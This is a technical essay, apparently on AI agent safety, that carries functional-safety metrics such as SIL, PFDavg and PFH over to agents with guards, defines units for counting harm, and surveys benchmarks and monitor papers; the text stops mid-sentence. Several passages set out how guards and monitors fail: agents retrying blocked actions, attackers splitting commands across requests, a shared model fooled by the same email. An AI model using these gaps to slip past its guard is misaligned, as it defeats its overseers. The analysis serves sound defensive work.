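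Choosing the wrong measure can be expensive. King describes an oil and gas project with a vessel that collects waste gas. A safety function opens a valve if the pressure gets too high, which the operators expected about 22 times a year. Two mechanical devices backed it up, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the calculation included a further factor of 0.2. The target was one explosion per million years. The high-demand method allows the function 0.05 dangerous failures a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1. The low-demand method requires a PFDavg of 0.0023, which is SIL 2 and costs more to design, install and maintain.

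King's mistake would have been on the safe side, but Eisinger and colleagues found that PFH formulas can underestimate the event rate for redundant systems. The high-demand formula relies on frequent demands to soon reveal a fault in one channel. With moderately frequent demands, one channel may stay dead for a long time, so the other is more likely to fail as well before anybody repairs the first.

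### The NTNU and SINTEF paper

IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, permits either measure in high demand mode but gives no guidance on choosing between them. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the research institute SINTEF, discusses this choice.

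If engineers set the requirement as a PFDavg, it gets stricter as demands become more frequent, because the product of the two has to stay below the tolerable event rate. If they set it as a PFH, the demand rate makes no difference. The paper works through a gas-flare system similar to King's, with a mechanical backup and a tolerable rate of one event in 10,000 years:

| Demands a year | Required PFDavg | Level | Tests needed a year |
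|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 36 |

The system needs 1.8 tests per demand. If the tolerable event rate were ten times lower, it would need 18 tests per demand, or 359 a year at 20 demands a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such schedules unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear out the valves.

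The test schedule is so heavy because, by the paper's figures, the function's components together fail dangerously about 0.036 times a year, while the target allows only 0.01. That limit assumes a backup that fails one time in 100, as the required values imply. Tests therefore have to catch about 70% of the faults before a demand exposes them.

Judged by PFH, the same function fails dangerously 3.6 times as often as allowed, however often engineers test it, because the PFH formula for a single channel doesn't contain the test interval. Engineers therefore can't use PFH to decide how often to test. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to real demands as tests under either measure, and they call for an industry guideline.

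### The third edition

The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, keeps the two tables and the lower limits of 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, which it describes as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Voting on the first part of the final text is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

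The new edition deals with AI mainly in its scope, where the draft divides AI software into three technology classes. The draft applies to the first class as it does to other software, and to the second only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For the third, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. A guard built on a large language model is presumably not in the first class. ISO/IEC TS 22440 was also unfinished when the comment period on its part with worked examples closed on 10 April 2026. For now, AI developers can borrow the standard's concepts, but they cannot simply certify a language-model guard to SIL 2.

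### The agent as hazard, the guard as protection

Lundteigen and Rausand describe how process plants divide the work. A control system keeps production stable, and a separate safety system responds if the control system fails or if something happens that it cannot manage, such as a fire. An AI agent with a guard has the same structure. The agent is the counterpart of the control system and can cause harm at any moment simply by acting, without any outside event. It is a continuous source of hazard, like a fly-by-wire system, so the natural measure for it is a rate: dangerous proposals per action or per hour. The guard is the counterpart of the safety system, and the natural measure for it is the probability that it misses a dangerous proposal. Together they give

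harm events a year = dangerous proposals a year × probability that the guard misses one

Training an agent to be more careful reduces the first factor, and improving the guard reduces the second. The measure in *CORA*, the share of all steps that are harmful and get past the guard, is the product of the two counted per step, so it doesn't show whether a low score comes from a careful agent or a good guard. An agent that proposes harm on 1 step in 100 and has a guard that misses 1 in 100 of those steps gets the same score as an agent that proposes harm on 1 step in 10,000 and has no guard.

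The guard checks every action, but only a dangerous proposal counts as a demand, just as a smoke alarm faces a demand only when there is smoke. The guard can also block a safe action by mistake, which engineers call a *spurious trip*. In the example service from the first section, where 1,000 instances each take 600 actions an hour, a guard that wrongly blocked one safe action in 10,000 would do so about 1,440 times a day. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that spurious trips can themselves cause danger. When a railway signalling system trips, staff have to direct trains by hand and are more likely to make mistakes. Similarly, the operator of an overcautious guard may be tempted to loosen it.

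### The mode changes with scale

Suppose that the agent in the example proposes a dangerous action once in 100 million actions. One instance takes about 5.3 million actions a year, so it proposes a dangerous one about every 19 years. A guard that serves only this instance is in low demand mode. If all 1,000 instances share the guard, it faces about 53 demands a year and is in high demand mode.

The next table shows how good the guard has to be if the company wants at most one expected harm event in ten years.

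| Instances sharing the guard | Demands a year | Mode | Highest acceptable miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | low | no guard needed |
| 19 | 1.0 | low | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.05 | high | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 53 | high | 0.0019 |
| 100,000 | 5,256 | high | 0.000019 |

The guard changes mode when the company starts its 20th instance, although the required miss probability hardly changes at that point. The company could keep every guard in low demand mode by running a separate copy for each of the 1,000 instances. The service would still produce 53 dangerous proposals a year, and the expected number of harm events would be the same. The mode is therefore a poor guide for AI. An operator should calculate the harm rate for the whole service from the demand rate and the miss probability, regardless of mode.

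PFH can be especially misleading here. Suppose the shared guard silently stops working once a year on average, and an engineer tests it once a day with a proposal it should block. Its dangerous failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than ten times the limit for SIL 1. But each outage lasts only half a day on average, so PFDavg is 1/730, or 0.0014, which is within the band for SIL 2. With 53 demands a year, outages cause about 0.07 harm events a year. Testing every hour would reduce this to 0.003.

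The tests that Lundteigen and colleagues considered unrealistic for valves are practical for software, because a software test uses almost no resources and causes no wear. Building the guard so that the agent cannot act while the guard is down would be better still. An outage would then stop work but would not be a dangerous failure.

The demand rate is the weakest number in the calculation. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, argues that process industries cannot check their assumed demand rates before operation, and that accidents can exceed the tolerable rate if demands turn out to be more frequent than assumed. The problem is probably worse for AI agents, because a new version of the model may behave differently and an attacker can deliberately provoke dangerous proposals.

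An agent may also try again after the guard blocks it. When a safety valve opens, the pressure falls and the demand ends, but an agent with an unfinished task may propose a slightly different version of the same dangerous action. If it tries ten versions and the guard has an independent 1% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6%. An operator who counts each blocked task as one demand would miss this added risk, so each attempt has to count as a separate demand.

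### Where hardware is a poor model for a learned guard

PFDavg for hardware describes parts that break at random. A valve might work today and stick next month, then be as good as new once a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. Some guard failures are similar, such as a crash or a configuration error that lets everything through. But many guards are models trained on examples to recognise dangerous actions. If such a guard doesn't recognise a certain kind of dangerous action, it misses that kind every time until somebody retrains or replaces it.

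Engineers call such failures *systematic*. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, quotes an ISO technical report and gives software bugs as an example. The fault already exists, and the failure occurs when input data activate it. According to the IEC draft, one cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling them, and a developer who has met all the standard's requirements may claim the target figure. The FAA's development assurance works similarly. A level in the table therefore depends partly on a disciplined engineering process, which a test score cannot replace.

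It can still make sense to give a learned guard a miss probability, even if the guard is entirely predictable, because which dangerous actions the agent proposes is random. Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of dangerous action, and the guard always recognises 99 of them and always misses the last. It then misses 1% of demands, and the example service has an expected 0.53 harm events a year.

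However, the 1% figure holds only for that mix. If a model update or an attacker makes the unrecognised kind the usual one, the guard misses nearly everything and the service causes about 53 harm events a year. The daily test still succeeds, because the guard has not broken and the test uses an action it recognises. The guard logs only the proposals it blocks, so the log has fewer entries and the agent looks safer to the operator.

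Checking each action twice also helps little when the guard is predictable, because the second check misses the same actions as the first. If the misses were random, a second check would reduce them from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A guard that uses a language model may give different answers to the same question, so a second check may catch some of the actions the first one missed, but it would be unsafe to assume that repeated checks are independent.

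Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, another reprint of IEC guidance, explains that the demand formula also holds only if the safety system is sufficiently independent of the equipment it protects and of that equipment's control system. If one cause can disable both, the hazard rate is higher than the formula gives. A guard built on the same model as its agent is an obvious example of this risk. An email that persuades the agent to pay a fraudulent invoice may also persuade the guard that the invoice is genuine. If one dangerous proposal in five had a shared cause of this kind, and the guard missed all of those plus 1% of the rest, it would miss 21% of demands. The service would then cause 11 harm events a year, although the estimate from tests on unrelated dangerous actions would still be about one every two years.

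## Defining an action, a task, an episode and an hour for an AI system

AI operators have no settled counts comparable to an airline's logged flight hours or a process plant's record of how often a pressure valve opened. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers define and measure agents, and reports that even the word "agent" lacks a standard definition. The example service has clear units only because it is invented, whereas a real operator has to extract them from logs. The choice of definition can change the harm rate by a large factor without any change in how dangerous the system is.

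Four tests help in choosing:

- *Countable.* Two people with the same log should arrive at the same number.
- *Large enough.* Somebody who sees the complete record of one unit, and nothing else, should be able to tell whether a harm event happened in it.
- *Hard to shrink.* The operator should not be able to lower the harm rate by cutting the same work into more units.
- *Speed-proof.* Today's rate should still be right if the same system does the same work ten times faster.

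The table needs three rows for the hour because it can mean an instance-hour, a service-hour or a *human-hour*. A human-hour is one hour of the time a skilled person would need to do the same work.

| Unit | Countable | Large enough | Hard to shrink | Speed-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes | Often not | No | Yes |
| Task | If every call carries a task label | Usually | Partly | Yes |
| Episode | If the operator logs complete resets | Usually | No | Not if the clock triggers resets |
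| Instance-hour | Once there is a rule for idle time | Can cut a run in two | No | No |
| Service-hour | Yes | Can cut a run in two | Yes, if the service stays whole | No |
| Human-hour | Only by estimate | Same as the task | Partly | Yes |

### The action

The software around a model determines what counts as an action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. The model generates an output from the history so far. A surrounding program, the *runtime*, applies its own rules to turn that output into a candidate action, which either calls a tool or ends the task with a final answer. After a tool call, the runtime adds the result to the history that the model reads next. A runtime with different rules might extract three actions from the same output.

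A workable definition of an action is one tool call that the runtime executes. Reading a file counts, because reading confidential data can be the first step in a leak. A call that a guard blocks does not count, because it has no effect outside the model. The operator should log it separately as a proposal to measure the guard. *CORA* counts blocked steps too, so an agent that keeps proposing calls that the guard blocks would get a better score per step.

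Actions are the easiest unit to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. It used single calls because the researchers had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into sessions. But agents that make many calls dominate the sample, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so an average harm rate per action would mostly describe coding agents.

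A Claude model classified 0.8% of those calls as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Dividing the number of irreversible harms by all calls therefore gives a rate 125 times lower than dividing by that 0.8%. Counting only the apparently irreversible calls resembles aviation's at-risk time, which covers only the part of a flight when a failure matters.

Splitting work into smaller calls also lowers the per-action rate. Suppose the example service pays the wrong account on one task in a million, which is 26 times a year or 5 times per billion actions. The developer then changes the file-reading tool to return one page at a time, and the average task grows from 200 actions to 400. The rate halves to 2.5 per billion actions, but the service still pays the wrong account 26 times a year.

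Batching lowers the action count. An agent can write one script that makes 500 payments, and the runtime logs a single call. If all 500 go wrong, an operator who marks each logged action as harmful or harmless records one harm event. Counting at the receiving end fixes this for any tool that changes something. Each payment in the payment system's records is then one action, whether it came from a script or a separate call. This is harder when a script changes many things in systems the operator doesn't control.

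### A leak with no unsafe step

An action can also be too small to contain the harm. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves the data to a working file and sends a message. Each step is reasonable, but the message includes the raw customer data, so together the steps leak it.

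To study such sequences, Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent's situation at each step by three things: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only go up, because they record the highest level reached so far. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, access to credentials alone is "elevated", while sensitive data combined with network access and an irreversible action is "violated". A run that reaches "violated" stays there.

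They treat a run as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of moving to each level on the next step depends only on the current level. To estimate these chances, they wrote 40 tasks in four categories and had a Claude Sonnet model do each one 5 to 10 times with simulated tools and files. This gave 357 runs with 2,947 steps in total. They labelled 85% of the steps with fixed rules and the rest with a second language model.

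| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% |

Over all the runs, there was about one violation per 16 steps, or 6%, but the risk at each step depended on the run's current level. In the estimated chain, the chance of a violation on the next step is zero at the safe level, 13% at the mild level, and 7% at the elevated and critical levels. The published matrix implies that a run that starts safe has about a 27% chance of a violation within 5 steps, 53% within 10 and 78% within 20.

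In this model, every agent that runs long enough commits a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to risk measures that cannot fall, but the simpler reason is that every level has a route to "violated". As they point out, real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the useful figure is the probability of a violation within the expected length of the task.

They also built a monitor that looks up the chance of an upcoming violation, given the kind of task and the current level, and raises an alarm if that chance is too high. In a test on 72 runs, it caught 94.7% of the runs with violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the runs without them. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. Showing the model the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

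This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The labels record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any. Some "violations" may therefore be properly cleaned summaries, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, and a judge would have been right to pass them. The monitor also has access to the task type. Over all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run without looking at any steps would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 171 (12%), about the same as the monitor. The simulated setting and the reliance on one model are further limits, although 19 runs with a smaller Claude model gave similar patterns.

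The case for looking beyond single actions doesn't depend on those scores. Sending an email is harmless after the system reads a public web page but may be a leak after it reads customer records. A reviewer can't tell which it was from the log entry for the email alone.

An operator can still state a bound per action, because the stretch of operation examined for harm need not match the unit used to divide the total. The operator can examine whole runs for harm events, then divide the number of events by the number of actions. Judging each action alone and adding up the verdicts would miss a leak that results from several actions together.

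### The task

A task begins when the system accepts a request from a person or program outside it. It ends when the system returns a result or gives up, or when the requester cancels. Everything the system does for the request in between belongs to the task, including the work of any other agents it starts.

To count tasks, a company has to label each request and pass the label along with every tool call. The company that runs the agent can do this, but the model's supplier often can't, as Anthropic's difficulty in linking requests shows.

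The task is a useful unit because customers think in tasks, and a task usually contains the whole chain of steps that leads to a leak. The harm rate per task also stays the same when a system runs faster.

Research on agent safety often counts this way too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, begin with a list of constraints for each setting, such as "verify the caller's identity", and have a language model check each task for violations. From these checks they derive three measures:

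- *Compliance* is the share of tasks without a violation.
- *Harm severity* is the average seriousness of the tasks that do have one. Each such task gets the weight of its worst violation: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.
- *Risk* is the share of tasks with a violation times their average seriousness.

Severity and risk are each reported as 1 minus the score, so higher is better. Compliance counts broken rules even when nobody is harmed. If an airline agent skips the identity check and the caller turns out to be the real account holder, the skipped check is still a violation, because an impostor could use the same gap.

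Because risk combines frequency and severity, agents that fail in different ways can have the same score. An agent with 100 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks has the same risk, 0.025, as one with 25 high-severity violations. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report compliance and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. Their severity weights span a much narrower range than aviation's limits. They count a high-severity violation four times as much as a low-severity one, while the FAA allows major failure conditions 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. Those weights may suit errors such as wrong refunds, but an operator whose agent could also cause a catastrophe would need a much wider scale.

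Because only the worst violation counts, a task with ten wrong refunds scores the same as a task with one. The measure is closer to the probability that a task goes wrong than to the expected number of harm events, and these two quantities differ more as tasks get longer.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models. In simulated airline customer service, the newest models violated the rules far less often than the older ones, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

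### Scoring whole runs

The same task can go differently each time because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. A task therefore has a probability of harm, and a single test run reveals little about it. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026), Lin, Suri and colleagues try to estimate that probability by searching the tree of runs an agent could produce. A judge model labels complete runs as safe or unsafe. The *safety score* is the share of the total probability that falls on safe runs, leaving out runs that are too unlikely.

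The evaluation covered four openly available models and 72 prompts. The usual test, which follows only a model's most likely choice at every point, had found all four models safe on some of these prompts. Even on those, the best model, Llama-3.1 70B, averaged only 0.88, so about 12% of the probability in the search was on unsafe runs. Over all 72 prompts, the two best models scored 0.53 and 0.52. These figures are not harm rates for a real service, because the prompts come from a safety benchmark and were deliberately selected to mix easy and hard ones. The search also leaves out unlikely runs, which seriously limits its use in supporting a bound of one in a million, since the rare failures may be among them.

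The framework counts a run with a malformed tool call as safe because the call never reaches the outside world. This is correct as a count of harm events, but it makes incompetent agents look safer. The score could fall after an upgrade only because the new model makes fewer malformed calls. Lin and colleagues note that this rule most helped the weakest model, Llama-3.1 8B, which still came last.

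*PASTABench* (2026), by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, contains 1,139 simulated runs. In each run, it marks the first turn with a visible sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, the first sign is a notice that some files are critical assets. The harmful turn comes later, when the agent bypasses the confirmation step and deletes them in bulk.

Sun and colleagues asked 16 models to follow the runs and interrupt at the right time. The best, GPT-4o, stopped the agent between the two turns and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of runs, compared with an average of 28%. On average, the models interrupted before any sign of danger in 47% of runs and late in fewer than 1%. Removing alarming words such as "knife" and "transfer" from the runs showed that many of the smaller models had been reacting to such words.

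Language models wrote the runs and labeled the turns, though human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the labels. Every run leads to danger, so the benchmark cannot provide a harm rate, and newer models may do better. It is still useful for choosing a unit because the evidence starts before the harmful action. A reviewer who sees only the bulk deletion would miss the warning the agent had already received.

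### How a task can shrink or drift

A customer who wants 100 invoices paid makes one request. If the operator counts it as 100 tasks, the harm rate per task can fall a hundredfold. Counting each retry as a new task has a similar effect. The best protection against this is to count requests as the customer made them, even when the system divides the work among several agents.

Trivial tasks can also dilute the rate. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample consisted of automatic checks that a system was still running, and these calls had an average risk score of 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent that performs such a check every minute adds 1,440 nearly harmless tasks a day. The operator should report these checks separately.

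Tasks change even without manipulation. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. One task may include several turns. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to cause harm, so the rate of harm per task can rise while the rate per action stays the same.

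The violation rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, 52% of all runs had a violation, but the rate was 3% for code debugging and 100% for communication. A service that moved from debugging to handling client emails would far exceed its old bound. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that agents have no fixed distribution of demands over which to calculate a failure rate, since they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. A bound per task therefore has to state the kinds of task it covers, preferably with a separate rate for each.

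### The episode

An episode is the continuous run between two resets, so where it ends depends on what a reset clears. An agent may carry over its conversation history, working files, long-term memory and open logins, and the episode ends only when the operator has cleared all of these. If the agent keeps notes in a shared folder, clearing its conversation every 8 hours doesn't end the episode, because something it read on Monday can still influence what it does on Thursday.

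The word "episode" can mislead because its meaning varies. Lassiter and Bent describe tests that measure navigating agents' success per episode, where an episode is one attempt to reach a goal. Here, such an attempt is a task.

The main advantage of the episode is that it can include harm that builds up over several tasks. An agent may read customer records for one request and send an email for another, so neither task alone contains the leak. Dai and colleagues describe an attacker who deliberately spreads the parts of a destructive command over several innocent-looking requests.

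Long episodes can be risky in themselves. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became hostile or professed love to users in long conversations. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. How errors build up over hours or days is still largely an open question, partly because existing benchmarks use episodes that last minutes.

An operator can increase the number of episodes by resetting the system more often. When the example service switches to hourly resets, it faces as many outside attacks a year as before, but their rate per episode falls to an eighth. The operator can compare the harm rate per task before and after the change to tell a real improvement, such as fewer double mistakes, from a drop caused only by counting more episodes.

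Resets by the clock also fail when the system speeds up. An agent that works ten times as fast takes ten times as many actions in an 8-hour episode, with ten times as many opportunities for drift. Resetting after a fixed number of actions keeps episodes comparable at any speed, provided the operator doesn't change how it counts actions.

### The hour

An instance-hour should be an hour in which an instance is working on a task. If an instance runs all day but works for only 6 hours, counting all 24 makes the harm rate four times lower. It is also safer to leave out time spent waiting, for example while a person decides whether to approve an action, because a waiting instance does little that could cause harm and counting that time would lower the rate.

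Hours are harder to count when agents start other agents. If a main agent and nine helpers work in parallel for an hour, the user sees one hour, but the operator should count ten instance-hours. Anthropic notes that helpers and faster models tend to shorten the time a turn takes. The same work then takes fewer hours, so the hourly harm rate rises even though the agent behaves no worse.

The only thing to define in a service-hour is the service, because nobody can pad or split an hour of clock time. A company could still divide its service into ten regional ones, each with its own limit, and so allow itself ten times the harm, much as a manufacturer can split one failure condition into two. A measured rate per service-hour is out of date as soon as the service does more work. A limit per service-hour remains more useful because it caps the harm to the public however much the system does.

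Hours of either kind can split a run. If an agent reads the records at 10:58 and sends the email at 11:03, neither hour contains both steps of the leak. A reviewer therefore has to look at complete runs and assign each harm event to the hour when it happened.

The human-hour doesn't depend on the system's speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to describe how difficult a task is. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In its own data, Anthropic found that only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs.

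A harm rate per human-hour would let a company compare an agent with the clerks who did the job before. But no log records how long a person would have taken, so somebody has to estimate it, and a supplier who puts a job at five hours when two and a half would be fair halves its reported harm rate. Some work, such as reading every message a company receives within seconds of its arrival, has no realistic human equivalent.

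Published figures may also use hours to mean the user's time. In an analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. A user with several sessions open at once would generate more instance-hours than that.

### What the log has to record

An operator doesn't have to settle on one unit before it starts to keep records. For every tool call, the log can hold:

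- labels for the instance, the episode, the task and the customer's original request;
- the start and finish times;
- the tool, what it did and how many outside effects it had;
- whether a guard blocked the call.

Anyone with access to these entries and a record of what each reset erased can count every unit in the table except the human-hour. The label for the original request is the easiest entry to neglect and the hardest to reconstruct later. Without it, a task that an agent shares with ten helpers may appear in the log as eleven unrelated tasks.

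For an agent that works on request, the task is usually the best unit to divide by, with a separate rate for each kind of task. The search for harm events should cover the whole episode, because a leak can begin in one task and end in another.

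## Converting a bound from one unit to another

Guards check one action at a time, while customers care about whole tasks, so an operator often has a bound per action and needs one per task. The three common ways to convert a bound are adding the risks, multiplying the chances of completing each action safely, and using an exponential formula for hours of operation. The results are close when the risk is small, but the methods rest on different assumptions, and if a method's assumption fails, the system can exceed the converted bound.

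### Adding and multiplying

Suppose that each of n actions causes a harm event with a probability of at most p. Then the probability that at least one of them does so is at most

n × p

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, converts a per-action bound into a per-task bound. If each of a task's n actions has at most probability p of causing harm, the expected number of harm events is the sum of those probabilities, which is at most n × p. The probability of at least one event is never higher than the expected number, so it is also at most n × p. This holds whether or not the actions are independent. If each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a 200-action task has at most a 0.02% chance.

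The other formula multiplies the chances that each action is harmless:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Multiplying the per-action chances of avoiding harm gives a lower bound for the task than adding the per-action bounds, but it is valid only if the per-action bound p limits the chance of harm at each action *given everything that has happened so far*. Consider an agent that makes one payment per task, at a random point among its 200 actions, and always pays the wrong account. Seen from the start of the task, each action has a 0.5% chance of being the wrong payment. Adding gives 100%, which is correct, while multiplying gives 63%. The chance that the next action is the wrong payment, given that it hasn't happened yet, starts at 0.5% and rises to 100% at the last action, so 0.5% is not a valid limit for every action.

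The condition is weaker than independence. Later actions may depend on earlier ones in any way, as long as the chance of harm at the next action is at most p after every harm-free history.

| Limit per action | 200 actions, adding | 200 actions, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% (2 expected events) | 87% |

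The two columns differ noticeably only at risks that few operators would accept, and adding needs the weaker assumption, so adding is the better default.

### From hours to tasks, and from tasks to actions

For a bound per hour, the counterpart of p is the hazard rate λ, the chance of a first harm event in the next moment, given none so far, divided by the length of that moment. If λ is constant, the exponential formula from the first section gives the probability of harm within a time t as 1 − e^(−λt). If the hazard rate varies but never exceeds λ, whatever has happened so far, the formula gives an upper limit on that probability. A task in the example service takes 20 minutes, so with a hazard rate of at most 0.0006 per instance-hour, the risk per task is at most 1 − e^(−0.0002), or 0.02%. This hazard rate bound matches a bound of one in a million per action only while the agent takes 600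 actions an hour.

Converting a bound from a larger unit to a smaller one is less reliable. A limit of 0.02% per 200-action task does not imply a limit of one in a million per action, because dividing by 200 gives only an average, and all the risk may come from a single action, such as a payment at the end. In that case, if a company reuses the agent for 20-action tasks that also end with a payment, the risk per task stays at 0.02% instead of falling to 0.002%.

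### A safe average and dangerous long tasks

The same problem arises when somebody measures an average harm rate per action and applies it to tasks of every length. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 tasks in the example service take 190 actions and the other takes 10,190, so the average is still 200 actions per task. The agent never causes harm in the first 190 actions of a task, but each later action has a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, perhaps because the agent has lost track of its original instructions.

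Over a year, the service performs 5.3 billion actions and causes an expected 5,256 harm events, so it meets a limit of one in a million per action. But all the harm occurs in the 26,280 long tasks, and about 18% of those cause at least one harm event. Multiplying the average rate per action by the number of actions in a long task would put that risk at only 1%.

The average also goes out of date quickly. If customers request two long tasks per 1,000 instead of one, the number of actions rises by only 5%, but the expected harm doubles. The union bound doesn't help, because it requires a limit that holds for each action in the task, and the average is 20 times too low for the later actions of a long task. An operator can solve this by measuring the rate separately for early and late actions, or for short and long tasks.

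### Why finer steps can make the sum worse

Robot engineers have studied a similar conversion. A robot might have to reach its goal with at most a 1% chance of hitting anything. Its planning software typically estimates the chance of a collision at a series of moments and combines the estimates, often by adding them. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) criticises this practice because the total can be far too high, so the software may reject every route when a safe one exists. The total also depends heavily on how finely the software divides time.

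Suppose a robot passes a pillar while its position sensor has a constant error. There is a 1% chance that the error is large enough for the robot to clip the pillar, and if it does, the two overlap for one second. The true risk is 1%. If the software checks ten moments within that second, it finds a 1% risk at each and adds them to get 10%. If it checks 100 moments, it gets 100%. This union bound is correct but useless, because the sum includes the same possible collision 100 times. Multiplying the chances of no collision at each moment, as if they were independent, would still give a risk of 63%.

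Adding per-step risks becomes loose in this way only if the risk at each step stays the same as the steps get shorter. If outside attacks arrive at a steady rate, halving the length of each step halves its risk, so the total doesn't change.

One could instead take the highest risk at any single moment, which is 1% here. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) does this for robots that move near people, on the grounds that it is unrealistic to treat collisions at different moments as independent. But this figure is a lower bound on the risk of the whole route, so an operator cannot offer it as a safety limit. It is exact for the constant sensor error, but ten independent 1% risks would add up to a 9.6% risk for the route.

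A better method, from the 2020 paper, adds up the chance of *entering* a collision during each interval instead of the chance of *being* in one at each moment. The robot enters the pillar's space only once, so the total stays at 1% however short the intervals are. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) also derives bounds that don't assume independence and stay tighter than the union bound as the time steps get shorter.

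With very coarse steps, the combined risk can instead come out too low. A robot can hit something between two checked moments, so neither adding nor multiplying the checked risks is certain to overestimate the true risk, as *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out. Similarly, an AI agent could run a script that makes 500 payments between two logged calls.

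Now suppose an agent copies a wrong account number into its notes at the start of one task in 10,000. A monitor that estimates, at every action, the chance that the agent is working from wrong data would report 0.01% each time. Added up over 200 actions, this comes to 2%, although only 0.01% of tasks are affected. If the developer then splits file reading into smaller calls and the task grows to 400 actions, the total rises to 4% with no change in the danger. So the monitor should estimate the chance that a new harm event begins at each action. (The dead backup on an aircraft is a different case, because that danger lasts as long as the fault.)

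### Dividing a task's limit among its actions

An operator can also use the union bound in reverse, starting with a limit for the whole task and giving each action a share of it. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot planning, describes the standard way to do this before proposing an alternative. With a total limit η, H time steps and m obstacles, each combination of step and obstacle gets η/(mH). For an agent with a limit of 0.1% per task, 200 actions and three kinds of harm event, each kind gets a limit of about 1.7 in a million per action.

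Splitting the limit equally wastes most of it on low-risk actions. The planner in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) also adds up the risks, but it moves unused allowance to the parts of the route that need more. An agent's guard could do the same. Suppose that 198 of the 200 actions read files, with a risk of at most one in 10 million each, and the other two are payments. Equal shares of a 0.1% limit would allow each payment a risk of only 5 in a million. But the file reads need only 2% of the limit in total, so each payment can have a risk of 490 in a million while the total stays at 0.1%.

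### A guard that listens to the most cautious plausible theory

Several recent proposals put a limit on each action, and they differ in how well that limit carries over to a task. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that doesn't require exact knowledge of how the world works. The guard uses many *theories*, each of which gives a probability that a given action causes harm. Each theory has a prior weight, which the guard updates as data come in. When the agent proposes an action, the guard takes the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold C.

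A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard's figure is at or above the true chance of harm given the history so far, for all proposed actions and all steps at once.

This is the kind of limit that a task needs. Because one δ covers every step, it enters the sum only once, so for the example service

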